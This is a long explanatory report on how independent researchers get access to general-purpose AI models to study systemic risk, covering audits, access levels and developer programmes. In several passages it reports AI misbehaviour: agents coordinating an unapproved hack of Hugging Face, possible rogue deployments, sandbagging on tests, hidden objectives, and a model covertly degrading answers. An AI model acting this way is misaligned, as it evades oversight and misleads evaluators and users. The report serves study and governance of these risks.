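# Access for independent researchers studying the systemic risks of general-purpose AI

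## Who studies systemic risk, and what only developers know

Independent researchers who study the systemic risks of general-purpose AI examine large-scale harms from the most capable AI models without working for the companies that make them. Those companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, study the same harms with their own staff and hold most of the evidence. Outside researchers can use the finished product like any customer, but they see unreleased models, training records and incident files only when a developer grants access or a law requires it. For years, developers mostly invited outsiders to test a finished model shortly before its release. By October 2026 that was changing, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent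 evaluators* (2026).

### The models and the risks

The European Union's AI Act defines both key terms. Under the definition that accompanies *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many downstream products. *Recital 97* distinguishes a model from an AI system, such as a chatbot, which its maker builds by adding parts such as a user interface to a model. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, so the newest models may not be covered until they are released.

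The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on the model and the people who use what they build. Bad medical advice from a chatbot might meet this test if it were repeated in thousands of clinics, but not if it reached only one patient, however serious the result.

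Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also has a rule of thumb. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. The 2026 revision of the law kept this threshold, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026). A model below the threshold can still count, because the Commission may designate it on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning from the Act's scientific panel.

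The 10^25 threshold may not be in the right place. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced.

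Signatories of that code promise to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. One misuse risk is that a model could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon.

A recent, smaller-scale example of loss of control occurred in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI used a message board the company had not approved to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, investigated the episode. The code's drafters have in mind a graver case, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

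A model that millions of people consult could pose a societal risk by shifting their opinions before an election, through long personal conversations in which no single user can detect the influence. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives a longer list of risks, from discrimination to chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

### Research inside the company

In-house risk research is the study of a model's risks by the developer's own staff. The European Commission's code describes reasonably well how this research should be done, but the commitments in it don't prove what any given company does.

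The people who run the tests need technical skill and knowledge of the hazard, such as biology or computer security. The code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. It also calls for the executive who monitors risk, at least in larger companies, to have no responsibility for research or product development. This separates that executive from the people under pressure to launch, but they all still work for the same employer.

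The work begins during training, when staff run light, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, for example whenever the computation used to train the model passes a certain amount. Before the model goes on the market, they carry out a full assessment in which they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. After release, the developer watches how the model behaves in use. For its most capable models, it also sends an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

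This work produces test results, monitoring data and written reports. The tests include question sets, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The monitoring data includes user complaints, logs and records of customers who broke the rules. In a risk report, the company uses all this to argue how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the risk is acceptable. Anthropic wrote one in August 2026, and METR staff assessed part of it using only the internal version, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains.

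Under the code, the AI Office receives the full report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

### Researchers outside the company

Unaffiliated academics, who have no agreement with the developer, can attack a public chatbot, compare rival products or measure bias in the answers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made the same point in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), but added that full assurance will often require the developer's collaboration. It also warned that researchers who get around a company's terms of service or technical controls run a legal risk.

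Independent evaluators are organisations that test models or review safety claims, usually by agreement with the developer. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies also give it access to their models for its research. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Apollo Research specialises in models that scheme or deceive, and the consulting firm Accenture has also entered the field. Some evaluators are now embedded in the developer's company, with access much like an employee's.

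The code counts an evaluator as "independent external" only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and the developer has no control over its conclusions. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic may not meet this test, because Anthropic pays for the work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

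Government institutes are public bodies with their own technical staff. The best known is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has no regulation to enforce, whereas the AI Office supervises developers under the Act. Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons, which helps them judge whether a model's answers on that subject are dangerous or only sound dangerous.

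Scientific panels mostly weigh evidence that other people have gathered. The AI Act's panel has 60 independent experts who advise public authorities and can send the AI Office a qualified alert. An international panel gave technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report (2026), which Bengio chaired. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members, who endorsed no particular policy.

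The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) counts 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models in 449 reports from government institutes, academia and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Outsiders can clearly study these models, but how much they can learn about the gravest risks depends on what the developer shows them.

### What only the developer knows

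The most obvious thing outside researchers lack is access to unreleased models. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Access to these models would help researchers assess what the technology can already do and whether it could cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise at this stage, when a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those of its makers, might try to corrupt its successor. Researchers who first test a model on its release day would be too late to catch such an attempt.

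In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them. Researchers with access only to public products probably could not have reached either conclusion.

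Training data and methods help to explain where a behaviour came from and whether a good test result means anything. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend), but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders struggle to tell whether training simply taught the model to game those tests. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes comparing intermediate versions of a model to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared, and inspecting the training environments that reward the model for what it does. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wants companies to say whether the model ever actively tried to undermine its own alignment training. He told TechCrunch that the public must currently trust companies to check this and report it truthfully, as Сизов (2026) relays in *Anthropic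 та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*.

A model may behave well because it has detected that someone is testing it. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, may reveal this when the answer does not. This reasoning is useful but imperfect evidence, since it can differ from whatever produced the answer. Developers often hide the raw text from customers.

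Logs of internal use show what AI agents do inside the company, what systems they can reach, and whether the company's monitoring covers them. Testing the model alone cannot show whether anyone would notice an agent misbehaving or what they would do next, because that depends partly on people. The logs also help show how much AI is speeding up the development of the next AI. The four companies in METR's pilot supplied private information on this subject too.

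Investigators can use incident records to learn what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, and whether the planned fix deals with the cause. After the Hugging Face hack, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. Their investigation concentrated on one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it could not give a full history of the problem. The Decoder reported that, for a thorough inquiry, METR would want to rerun every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

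Customer usage records show who is trying to misuse a model, how often its safeguards fail in practice, and how many people a fault would reach. They are therefore central to studying societal risks, which depend on how widely a model is used as well as on what it can do. An academic can prove that a safeguard is breakable without learning whether anyone has broken it to do harm. Usage records also contain many private conversations, so developers have reasons to guard them besides protecting their own reputations.

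Some of this knowledge is not written down. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Developers also cannot publish everything they know. Anthropic argues that some of the information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A developer knows its own models and incidents well but has no comparable view of those of its competitors.

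### Three disputes

Few people on either side want only one kind of research. They disagree about how much weight outside study deserves, and what it costs.

A long-standing complaint about in-house research is that it involves conflicts of interest. Employees who find a serious danger may cause their employer to cancel a launch, so their reassurances are less credible than those of someone with no stake in the result. Defenders of in-house research reply that outside evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access can be just as reluctant to offend it as employees are.

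Duplicated effort matters because experts are scarce. If the developer has already run the tests with better access and more computing power, outsiders who repeat them spend months learning what the company already knew. The counterargument is that a team rarely finds the flaw in its own method, and a second team with different assumptions may find it before an accident exposes it.

Sceptics say that giving outsiders access delays fixes, because engineers have to spend time preparing the access and answering questions. Supporters say that outsiders find dangers the company missed, and that a company fixes a danger sooner when somebody else knows about it.

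## What outside researchers need to see

Outside researchers can find a danger that the developer missed only if they can see enough of the model. How much they need to see depends on what they are studying. A researcher can test whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack by asking it many times and in many ways, but even unlimited questioning may not reveal whether the model has a hidden aim.

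### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for types of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to the model itself. It adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and uses the model.

With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs, as any customer of a chatbot could. The researcher can run standard question sets and search, by hand or by program, for inputs that make the model produce something harmful. These tests can show that a model is able to give a harmful answer, but they can't rule it out, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. A researcher who sees only the final reply may also be unable to tell whether the model declined to answer or a separate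 filter blocked it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, since Casper and colleagues report that its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning.

Grey-box access adds some internal information. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Researchers who see these scores, or the probabilities derived from them, can tell how close the model came to a different answer, so they need fewer trials to estimate how often it would give one. They may also see some of the model's activations, the values it computes while handling a particular input. This information can make measurements more precise, but researchers can rarely use it to explain why the model behaves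 as it does.

White-box access gives researchers the whole model, including its activations, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result. Researchers can use gradients to search systematically for attacks. The attacks they find often look like gibberish, and a person guessing at prompts would almost never find them. Researchers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) to see whether it regains dangerous abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

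Researchers can also look for concepts inside the model. If they suspect that a model panders to its users' politics, black-box tests can only give them examples of even-handed answers as evidence that it doesn't. With white-box access, they can train a probe, a small program trained to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if good probes keep failing, that is stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way. It is not proof, because a better probe might succeed. White-box access also doesn't show how many people use the model or whether anyone at the company reads the safety alerts.

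To answer those questions, researchers need outside-the-box access, for example to usage records, logs and staff. The company's own test results help them choose tests that it has not run, and its code can save them weeks or months of rebuilding. However, researchers cannot establish from documents alone what the model does, and the documents may be incomplete or wrong.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access for a related reason. Outputs undeniably come from the system, so they are more conclusive evidence than code or documents. Black-box tests also cost little, reveal no trade secrets, and still work after the developer changes how it trains the model. Cen and Alur therefore consider black-box access the minimum for any auditor, though they accept that it cannot show what a developer intends or whether the developer follows good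 practice.

One way to decide how much access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the model is safe, and whoever disputes it must supply the evidence. The auditor then sets how often the test may wrongly fail a safe model or pass a dangerous one. These two choices are the hard decisions. Once they are made, statistics can show what evidence the test requires, and therefore what access the auditor needs.

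### What researchers lacked in 2023

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts the ways researchers work with a language model into five categories: sampling its outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and a "meta" category. The last covers training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and facts about how the developer built them.

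They then collected 66 AI safety papers and recorded what access each one had used. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and in 26 of those they studied models they had internal access to. Academics wrote 18, of which only one relied on internal access and ten used open-source models. Six papers relied solely on an API, a connection that lets a program query a model. Five of those six were evaluations, and none was about alignment or interpretability, the study of how a model works inside.

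The search began with publications from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. It also missed projects that researchers had abandoned. Twelve interviews partly filled that gap. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Eight interviewees complained that they lacked basic information about the models they studied. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, but several sources later told the author that the developer had not used that method on the model.

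Interviewees thought that ordinary sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, though perhaps not for evaluations of later models. One said that for interpretability "you'd need everything".

From these findings Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API". It would give researchers:

- information about a model's size, training and data
- logits, and a choice of methods for turning them into text
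- continued access to old versions, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning
- families of models that differ in one respect, such as size

They left out access to inspect or modify a model's internals, which they considered too sensitive while the methods that need it were still immature. They followed a principle of "minimal sufficient access", under which researchers should get the least access that lets them do the work, and only the most trusted should get the most sensitive kinds. This limits the damage from leaks, but it assumes that everyone knows in advance what the work requires. An evaluator may discover only after the first round of tests that a low score needs a closer look, and a fixed allowance can end the investigation at that point.

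### Three levels for testing dangerous capabilities

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When suitable |
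|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters switched on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; the standing instructions and tools the model will have; the company's statements about its own tests; how safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
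| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; token probabilities; the filters' verdicts | Detailed settings for tools and sampling; a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; safety training data; rules on employee access | More than 20 business days | Models with a step-change in capability, when the release decision depends on the results, or when secure tools can support white-box access |

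Even AL1 gives evaluators far more access than customers get. Filters and refusals can hide a model's capabilities, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to remove both. They think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risk. AL3 was more experimental, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

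They separate access, information and time because none can fully replace another. Black-box testers may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, even if they have the entire training dataset. Detailed documents are little use to evaluators without time to read them, and external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. More information or deeper access can make up for some lost time. For example, token probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer trials.

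AL1 provides at least 20 business days of access, but Charnock and colleagues also describe it as leaving too little time to design new tests. They based the levels on public information, so private arrangements may already provide more access. They also matched the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code's wording can be interpreted in other ways.

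Researchers define these access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box access, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count it as grey-box. Helpful-only models are black-box in the first scheme and outside-the-box in the second. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. A statement that evaluators had "black-box access" could therefore mean that they used the public product, or that they removed every safeguard and read the model's reasoning. Readers need a list of what the evaluators received.

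### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two auditors with the same access can deserve different amounts of trust, depending on how long they spent on the audit and how often they accepted the company's claims without checking them. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They also provide a table of what auditors might request. For the model, it covers queries, fine-tuning, internals, and versions with few safeguards. For the company, it includes system logs, records of computing use, board minutes, incident reports, emails about safety decisions, interviews with staff, and casual conversations with employees, which can reveal how a process works in practice.

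An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditors can query several versions of the system, switch off its filters, and see limited private information. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal and obvious discrepancies between a company's policies and its documents. Because they take most of what the company tells them at face value, they would probably miss deliberate concealment.

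At AAL-2, auditors work for months with grey-box access, samples of training logs, and records of decisions, and they interview staff across several departments. They rerun some of the company's tests to check that it conducted them as described, which can expose careless work or selective reporting of good results. They could still miss a secret training run or a problem in an area they did not sample.

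AAL-3 auditors would have white-box access to every model, authority to examine any decision, and several years to do it. AAL-4 audits would also be designed for the possibility that the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect sites without warning and check the hardware, with a rigour that Brundage and colleagues compare to arms control.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but guessed that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

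A higher level mainly protects against assuming that what is true of one part of a company's systems is true of all of them. A company may run dozens of versions of its models, including some that have wider permissions inside the company than any customer gets. An audit can correctly find the main product safe while a riskier version runs elsewhere. The product can also change after the audit if engineers relax a filter or connect a new tool.

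### What tests of behaviour cannot show

Deeper access matters most when someone claims that a property is absent. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, although most accepted tests examine only its behaviour. A model that conceals a hidden objective whenever someone tests it would produce the same test record as a model without one, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

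Seth and Sankarapu limit this argument to claims that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to set limits on bias. For claims of absence, they think evidence from inside the model is necessary, though they say interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply all of it.

Defenders of behavioural testing reply that regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept probabilistic evidence rather than requiring certainty. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand far better how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. The distinction is fair, but their thought experiment depends on perfect concealment. A real model's concealment may fail when testers vary the setting, read its chain of thought or make the test hard to tell from ordinary use. Each test that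 finds no concealment is therefore some evidence that there is none, though nobody can say exactly how strong.

An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic supports both sides. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. One team trained a mixture of sandbagging and honest models, and a second team tried to tell them apart.

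In a practice round with simple models, black-box methods mostly worked. Against models that the first team had made harder to catch, the same methods missed sandbagging and made honest models look suspicious. Probes of the models' activations did better but also gave false alarms. Training each model briefly on the test task worked best, restoring the full performance of every sandbagging model. This sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training a model not to refuse requests did not uncover the hidden abilities.

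Briefly training a model on the task is in one sense a behavioural method, because evaluators still judge the model by its answers. It shows that a well-designed test can reveal a great deal without anyone interpreting the model's internals. But it requires permission to fine-tune, which ordinary black-box access does not include. It also works on skills with a clear right answer, and has no obvious equivalent for a hidden objective.

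The experiment involved only ten models and one team of testers. The first team had trained the sandbagging into its models directly, and Taylor and colleagues caution that models that learned to sandbag on their own might be harder to restore. Results for probes vary widely. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. An opposing team was trying to confuse the testers in the auditing game, which may explain much of the difference.

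### How a false all-clear arises

A test can be run honestly and still mislead, as this example with invented numbers shows. Evaluators give two versions of a model 100 trials each of a dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected computer. The released version refuses in 95 trials, attempts the task in the other five, and succeeds in three. A helpful-only version, which lacks refusal training, attempts the task in all 100 trials and succeeds in 60.

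| Invented results from 100 trials | Released model | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 95 | 0 |
| Failed attempts | 2 | 40 |
| Successes | 3 | 60 |

Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds more than 20% of the time. Evaluators who can test only the released model, and who count a refusal as a failure, report a success rate of 3%, so the company adds no safeguards. If the same model would succeed 60% of the time without refusals, the company should have added them.

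An evaluator might exclude the refusals and find that the model succeeded in three of its five attempts, which is also 60%. But five attempts are too few to rely on, because they are compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%. The five prompts that the model didn't refuse may also be unusual. The helpful-only result is much more reliable, since 60 successes in 100 trials suggest a true rate of roughly 50–70%.

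Stricter statistics would not fix the first test. Suppose the evaluators adopt a cautious version of the approach that Cen and Alur recommend and presume that the model's success rate is at least 20% until the evidence shows otherwise. If the released model's rate were that high, the chance of three or fewer successes in 100 trials would be less than one in a million, so the evaluators would confidently reject the presumption of danger. That conclusion would be correct for the released model under these test conditions, but it would understate the model's underlying skill.

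Both percentages are useful if the report explains what they measure. The 3% is the success rate with the model's refusals working, and the 60% is what a criminal might get by stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak, a way around the refusals. Even a 3% rate offers little protection against a persistent user. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 23 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 50 times has a 78% chance.

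Lack of time makes a false all-clear more likely. If evaluators can run only 20 trials on the released model, they have a 54% chance of seeing no successes. They could then accurately report that they "found no evidence" of the skill, but 20 failures in a row cannot rule out a success rate as high as 14%. With the helpful-only version, the chance of no successes is about one in 90 million.

The 60% score is only a minimum, because better prompts or tools might raise it and the model might be sandbagging. Removing refusals stops a model from openly declining to help, but not from pretending to try. If the helpful-only version had also scored 3%, the evaluators would need to fine-tune it on the task before they could trust the result.

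### Matching access to the question

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn that deeper access may not bring proportionally greater benefits, and that there is little evidence about what each kind of access adds. They also regard existing classifications of access as provisional. A researcher who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning would get no help from full access to the model's weights, but might find the answer in a few emails. The minimum access a researcher needs therefore depends on the kind of question as well as on how dangerous the model may be.

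| Research question | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can users get dangerous help from the released product? | Black-box queries with the normal safeguards on, in large numbers | A "no" covers only the attacks that researchers tried |
| Does the underlying model have a dangerous skill? | Black-box queries to a helpful-only version with filters off | A low score may reflect weak prompts or sandbagging |
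| Is the model hiding a skill during tests? | Grey-box access that includes fine-tuning on the test task | A higher score may mean that the model has just learned the skill |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | White-box access, together with behavioural tests | Researchers may find signs of one, but cannot yet rule it out |
| Does the company follow its own rules when it releases a model? | Outside-the-box access to decision records, logs and staff | Staff may conceal problems, or auditors may sample the wrong decisions |

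## Research access for academics and unaffiliated researchers

A researcher who has no contract with a developer normally gets black-box access to released models, on the same terms as any other customer. Developers give deeper access to a few chosen groups. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Other researchers have to pay for queries, risk losing their accounts when they test forbidden behaviour, and may find that the model is withdrawn before anyone can check their results.

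### Applying for credits

Anyone in a supported country can open an account and buy queries straight away, so research credits save researchers money but don't give them a different kind of access. The terms below come from Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and OpenAI's application page.

| | Anthropic (May 2026) | OpenAI (June to August 2026) |
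|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Researchers affiliated with a university or other research organisation, and nonprofits that do research |
| What they get | $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases | Up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months |
| Which models | Standard public models, without fine-tuning | Any public model |
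| Who decides | Anthropic, once a month | OpenAI, once every three months |
| Exemption from usage rules | None | None |

The amounts have not changed since July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* compared seven developers. What $1,000 buys depends on the experiment. It would cover 20,000 short questions at a hypothetical five cents each, but only 100 attempts at a long task for an AI agent if each attempt cost $10. A researcher who saw no successes in 100 attempts still couldn't rule out a true success rate of about 3%.

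OpenAI's affiliation rule excludes people who work alone, while Anthropic lists no such condition. OpenAI also takes longer, because it reviews applications in March, June, September and December and expects to pay out four to six weeks after each review. Someone who applies in early July may wait until November. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It reserves the right to reject applicants for any reason and does not reply to those who are unsuccessful.

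OpenAI's list of suggested topics includes interpretability, but the credits pay only for public models, and customers can't see a model's activations through an ordinary API. An applicant with an interpretability proposal would probably have to carry it out on another company's open model.

The Future of Life Institute found no comparable credit programme at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, although Google DeepMind supplied many mentors to MATS, an independent research seminar. These findings are more than a year old, so any of the five may have started such a programme since.

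Fellowships offer more money and advice. Anthropic funds and mentors its fellows for four months and accepts people without previous experience, but the fellows mainly use open models and public APIs. OpenAI's safety fellowship, which runs until February 2027, provides a stipend and computing resources but no access to internal systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*.

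OpenAI is much more generous to scientists who want to use its products for other research. In July 2026 it announced free access to ChatGPT's advanced features for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists*, 2026). The program may greatly help scientists in fields such as chemistry, but it gives researchers who study ChatGPT's own risks no more access than a paying customer has.

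### Rules and filters that get in the way

Testing a model's safeguards requires asking it for things the developer forbids. Anthropic applies its normal enforcement to researchers with credits and acts when an organisation's prompts break the rules too often. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an internal exemption, though this favours people with contacts at the company. Those who study jailbreaks can apply to a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws.

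A researcher who loses an OpenAI account over safety work can appeal. A case from October 2026 gives some idea of what that can involve, though it concerned computer security rather than systemic risk. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) that OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "cyber abuse" after the researcher used its tools to take apart the software of their own Samsung television. OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days and considerable public complaint. A lesser-known academic might have waited longer, and even 11 days is a serious loss for someone with a conference deadline.

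Filters can also spoil research even when researchers keep their accounts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The company described its target as "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model) and gave examples such as building training infrastructure. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that nobody can draw a clear line between such work and much of safety and alignment research.

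A hidden limit is worse for measurement than a refusal, because a deliberately poor answer looks like a lack of skill. Someone measuring how well Fable could speed up AI research might have published a score that was too low and had no way to notice.

Anthropic backed down the day after the release, keeping the restriction but making it visible. An older model, Opus 4.8, now answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice each time. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic warned that visible limits might block more harmless requests at first. They still seem better for research, because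 a researcher can at least report which requests the filter caught.

In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argues that Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit staff the model without these safeguards, and that it could manage the remaining risk by checking who its customers are. Anthropic already does something similar in other fields. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations that pass its checks can get its most capable model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several other models. A political scientist who studies mass manipulation doesn't obviously fit either programme. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* predicts fewer false alarms but no change in Anthropic's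 strict approach.

### Repeating a study

Other researchers can repeat an experiment exactly only if they can use the same model with the same safeguards. Soon after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Mythos 5, its more restricted counterpart, because of a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with new safeguards. Anyone partway through a study using either model had to stop, and those who resumed with Fable 5 could not assume that their later results were comparable with their earlier ones.

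Permanent withdrawal of a model is worse. Bucknall and Trager wanted a research API to provide continued access to old versions, among other things, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises this in the terms of its credit programme. OpenAI's credits also expire after a year, and it does not extend them, so a researcher whose critics ask for a rerun two years later needs a new grant as well as the old model. If researchers save every prompt, answer, date and version name, others can check the analysis, but without the model they can't test whether it would give the same answers again or try a prompt that the first team forgot.

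### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Researchers who run a copy on their own computers get white-box access without applying to anyone, and no developer can close their account or change the model during a study. They need enough computing power, which can be expensive for the largest models. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as publishing the weights of their most advanced models, while Google and xAI had published only those of less advanced ones.

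Researchers can use open models to develop methods and to show that something is possible. If a team trains an open model to hide its abilities and then finds a probe that detects this, others can examine and improve the probe. A team can also use an open model's gradients to search for attacks and then try them on a closed product. Trying them on the product is an ordinary black-box test, with the usual account problems.

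Researchers can't tell from open models whether a particular closed model has the same fault. Its developer may have used different training data, a different way of teaching it to refuse, and filters that outsiders can't inspect. A probe that works on one model may fail on another. If the closed model is more capable, it may also have skills that no open model has yet, and these are the skills most likely to create systemic risk. Researchers also can't learn from an open model how people or AI agents use a closed one. A study of open models can therefore give good reason to look for a danger in closed models, but it is only weak evidence of whether the danger is there.

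### The safe-harbour proposal

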